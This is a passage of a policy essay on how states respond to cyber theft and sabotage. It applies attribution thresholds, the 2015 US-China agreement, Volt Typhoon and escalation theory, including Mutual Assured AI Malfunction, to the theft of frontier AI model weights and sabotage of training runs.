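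Voters also want to know who carried out a cyberattack before they support a response. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) used an experiment with 2,025 Americans to measure how sure people needed to be. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) puts the threshold at about 60% certainty, though it varies with the presumed attacker.

This threshold would protect a covert saboteur more than a thief. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a training run failed because of sabotage, and 80% sure that China was responsible if it was sabotage. The chance that China sabotaged the run is then 56%, just below the threshold. After a theft, the developer may be almost certain that somebody copied the weights, so 80% confidence about who did it would be enough. A government might act on less certainty than its voters want, especially if it can retaliate in secret.

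### Indictments, a promise and sanctions

The United States has mostly answered Chinese theft of commercial secrets with law and diplomacy. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, though it had little prospect of bringing them to trial. In September 2015, after American officials had threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. Valeriano and Jensen say that the United States also retaliated covertly against Chinese hacking in this period.

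Chinese commercial hacking seemed to decline, although some security researchers said the decline began before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Lohn remembers the optimism of 2015, but said in 2026 that he heard much less of it. He thinks China's leaders treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology.

The 2015 promise would have given AI developers limited protection even if both sides had kept it, because it covered theft for commercial advantage but not traditional spying. A frontier model is a commercial product, but it can also find flaws in military software and help design weapons. A government that stole one could therefore say it did so for national security.

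The threats of September 2026 targeted companies. After the American agencies' advisory on distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, CNN reported. The Entity List restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. Bessent committed himself to very little, and President Trump was due to host Xi later that month, with AI among the topics. Congress was also moving cautiously. Senators had introduced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, but Lohn doubted that it would deter theft.

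Governments have responded similarly mildly to spying by state agencies. In August 2026, the Justice Department seized the domains of Chinese contractors who had worked for China's security ministry and its army. Lee reports that they targeted NASA and the Senate, and that in 2024 they broke into US Department of Energy laboratories. Taiwan's government networks faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, and Lee found that officials and business people there mentioned such figures without much alarm.

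These cases suggest that a state could copy a good deal of AI technology and face only consequences it could tolerate. But they involve distillation, trade secrets and government files, and no government has yet had to show publicly how it would respond to the theft of a frontier model's weights.

### Volt Typhoon and the meaning of a foothold

American officials have sometimes reacted more strongly to a rival's unused access to networks than to its theft of secrets. A Chinese state-backed hacking group, known in the United States as Volt Typhoon, broke into the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies involvement. There is no public evidence that the group has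 used this access to cause damage.

The United States removed the group's malware from hundreds of routers, published its methods and told companies to look for it. The government did not announce any retaliation. So the discovery of a foothold that could be used for sabotage caused great concern but did not lead to open conflict, at least while relations were fairly calm.

The agencies inferred the hackers' purpose largely from their choice of targets. A water company has few secrets that a foreign government would want, so a spy who stays in its network for years probably has another purpose, such as sabotage. This reasoning fails at an AI developer, where almost everything is worth stealing and much of it is also worth damaging. An intruder near the training system might be reading research plans, waiting to copy the next model or preparing to corrupt it. An intrusion into the building's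 power supply would be easier to interpret, because it contains nothing to copy.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between China and the United States might escalate, warns that a state could mistake intelligence gathering for preparation for an attack and might then strike first, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, worries about the same mistake in nuclear command systems, where a government might wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. A state caught stealing model weights could not easily correct such a mistake, because it would first have to admit the intrusion.

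Valeriano and Jensen think that when states adopt aggressive cyber strategies, their rivals start to treat every intrusion as the first step of an attack, and so become more likely to mistake espionage for an attack. The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would encourage that suspicion if governments came to believe it, because they would expect rivals to escalate from espionage to sabotage. This makes theft riskier than the record of ordinary espionage suggests, because a thief discovered before the copying is complete may face the response intended for a saboteur.

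### When theft might be answered as an attack

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies find hardly any link between cyberattacks and escalation, and that scholars explain this partly by how weak most attacks have been. None of the 433 incidents up to 2020 threatened to change which country was the most powerful. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, accepts that states can compete in cyberspace day to day without escalation, but it finds no evidence that this holds in a military crisis and sees good theoretical reasons to expect greater danger then.

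Past responses are therefore a reasonable guide to how a state would react to the theft of an ordinary commercial model, or to sabotage that delayed a training run by a few weeks when tensions were low. They are a poor guide if the victim expects the stolen model to automate AI research, or if the two countries are already close to fighting over Taiwan.

Retaliation for the theft of an AI model can limit the harm as well as punish the thief. When a spy steals the plans of an aircraft, retaliation does little to undo the theft. A stolen research model, however, becomes dangerous through use, and the thief cannot hide the large data centres it needs for research as easily as it can hide copies of the file. The victim therefore has a practical reason to sabotage those data centres. The president in *AI 2027* authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2, and a president who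 thought those attacks had failed might consider harsher measures.

The victim's reason to attack is strongest soon after the theft, before the thief has put the model to use. If the victim discovers the theft six months later, the thief may already have used the model to train a successor, and an attack would achieve less. So staying hidden can protect a thief from the most dangerous kind of retaliation.

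Limited sabotage creates different incentives. If a developer has lost only two weeks, its government gains little by retaliating for damage that is already repaired, and it may not want other rivals to learn that the sabotage worked. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which considers when cyber capabilities might invite war, defines stability as a system's tendency to return to its original position after a push. Small, repairable sabotage could leave a rivalry stable in this sense, but a theft that led the victim to attack the thief's data centres, and the thief to attack in return, would not. Even so, a victim would probably not tolerate small sabotage indefinitely, since two-week delays add up.

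Harm to civilians could make sabotage much more dangerous than theft. Corrupting a training run hurts the developer, but cutting a data centre's power may also cut off nearby homes and hospitals. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. He suggests that supporters of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, away from other important infrastructure, so that rivals could sabotage them with less loss of life. Remoteness would not help if the data centre also ran models for hospitals or the armed forces. The attacker might mean only to delay the next model, but the victim might see an attack on services its people already used.
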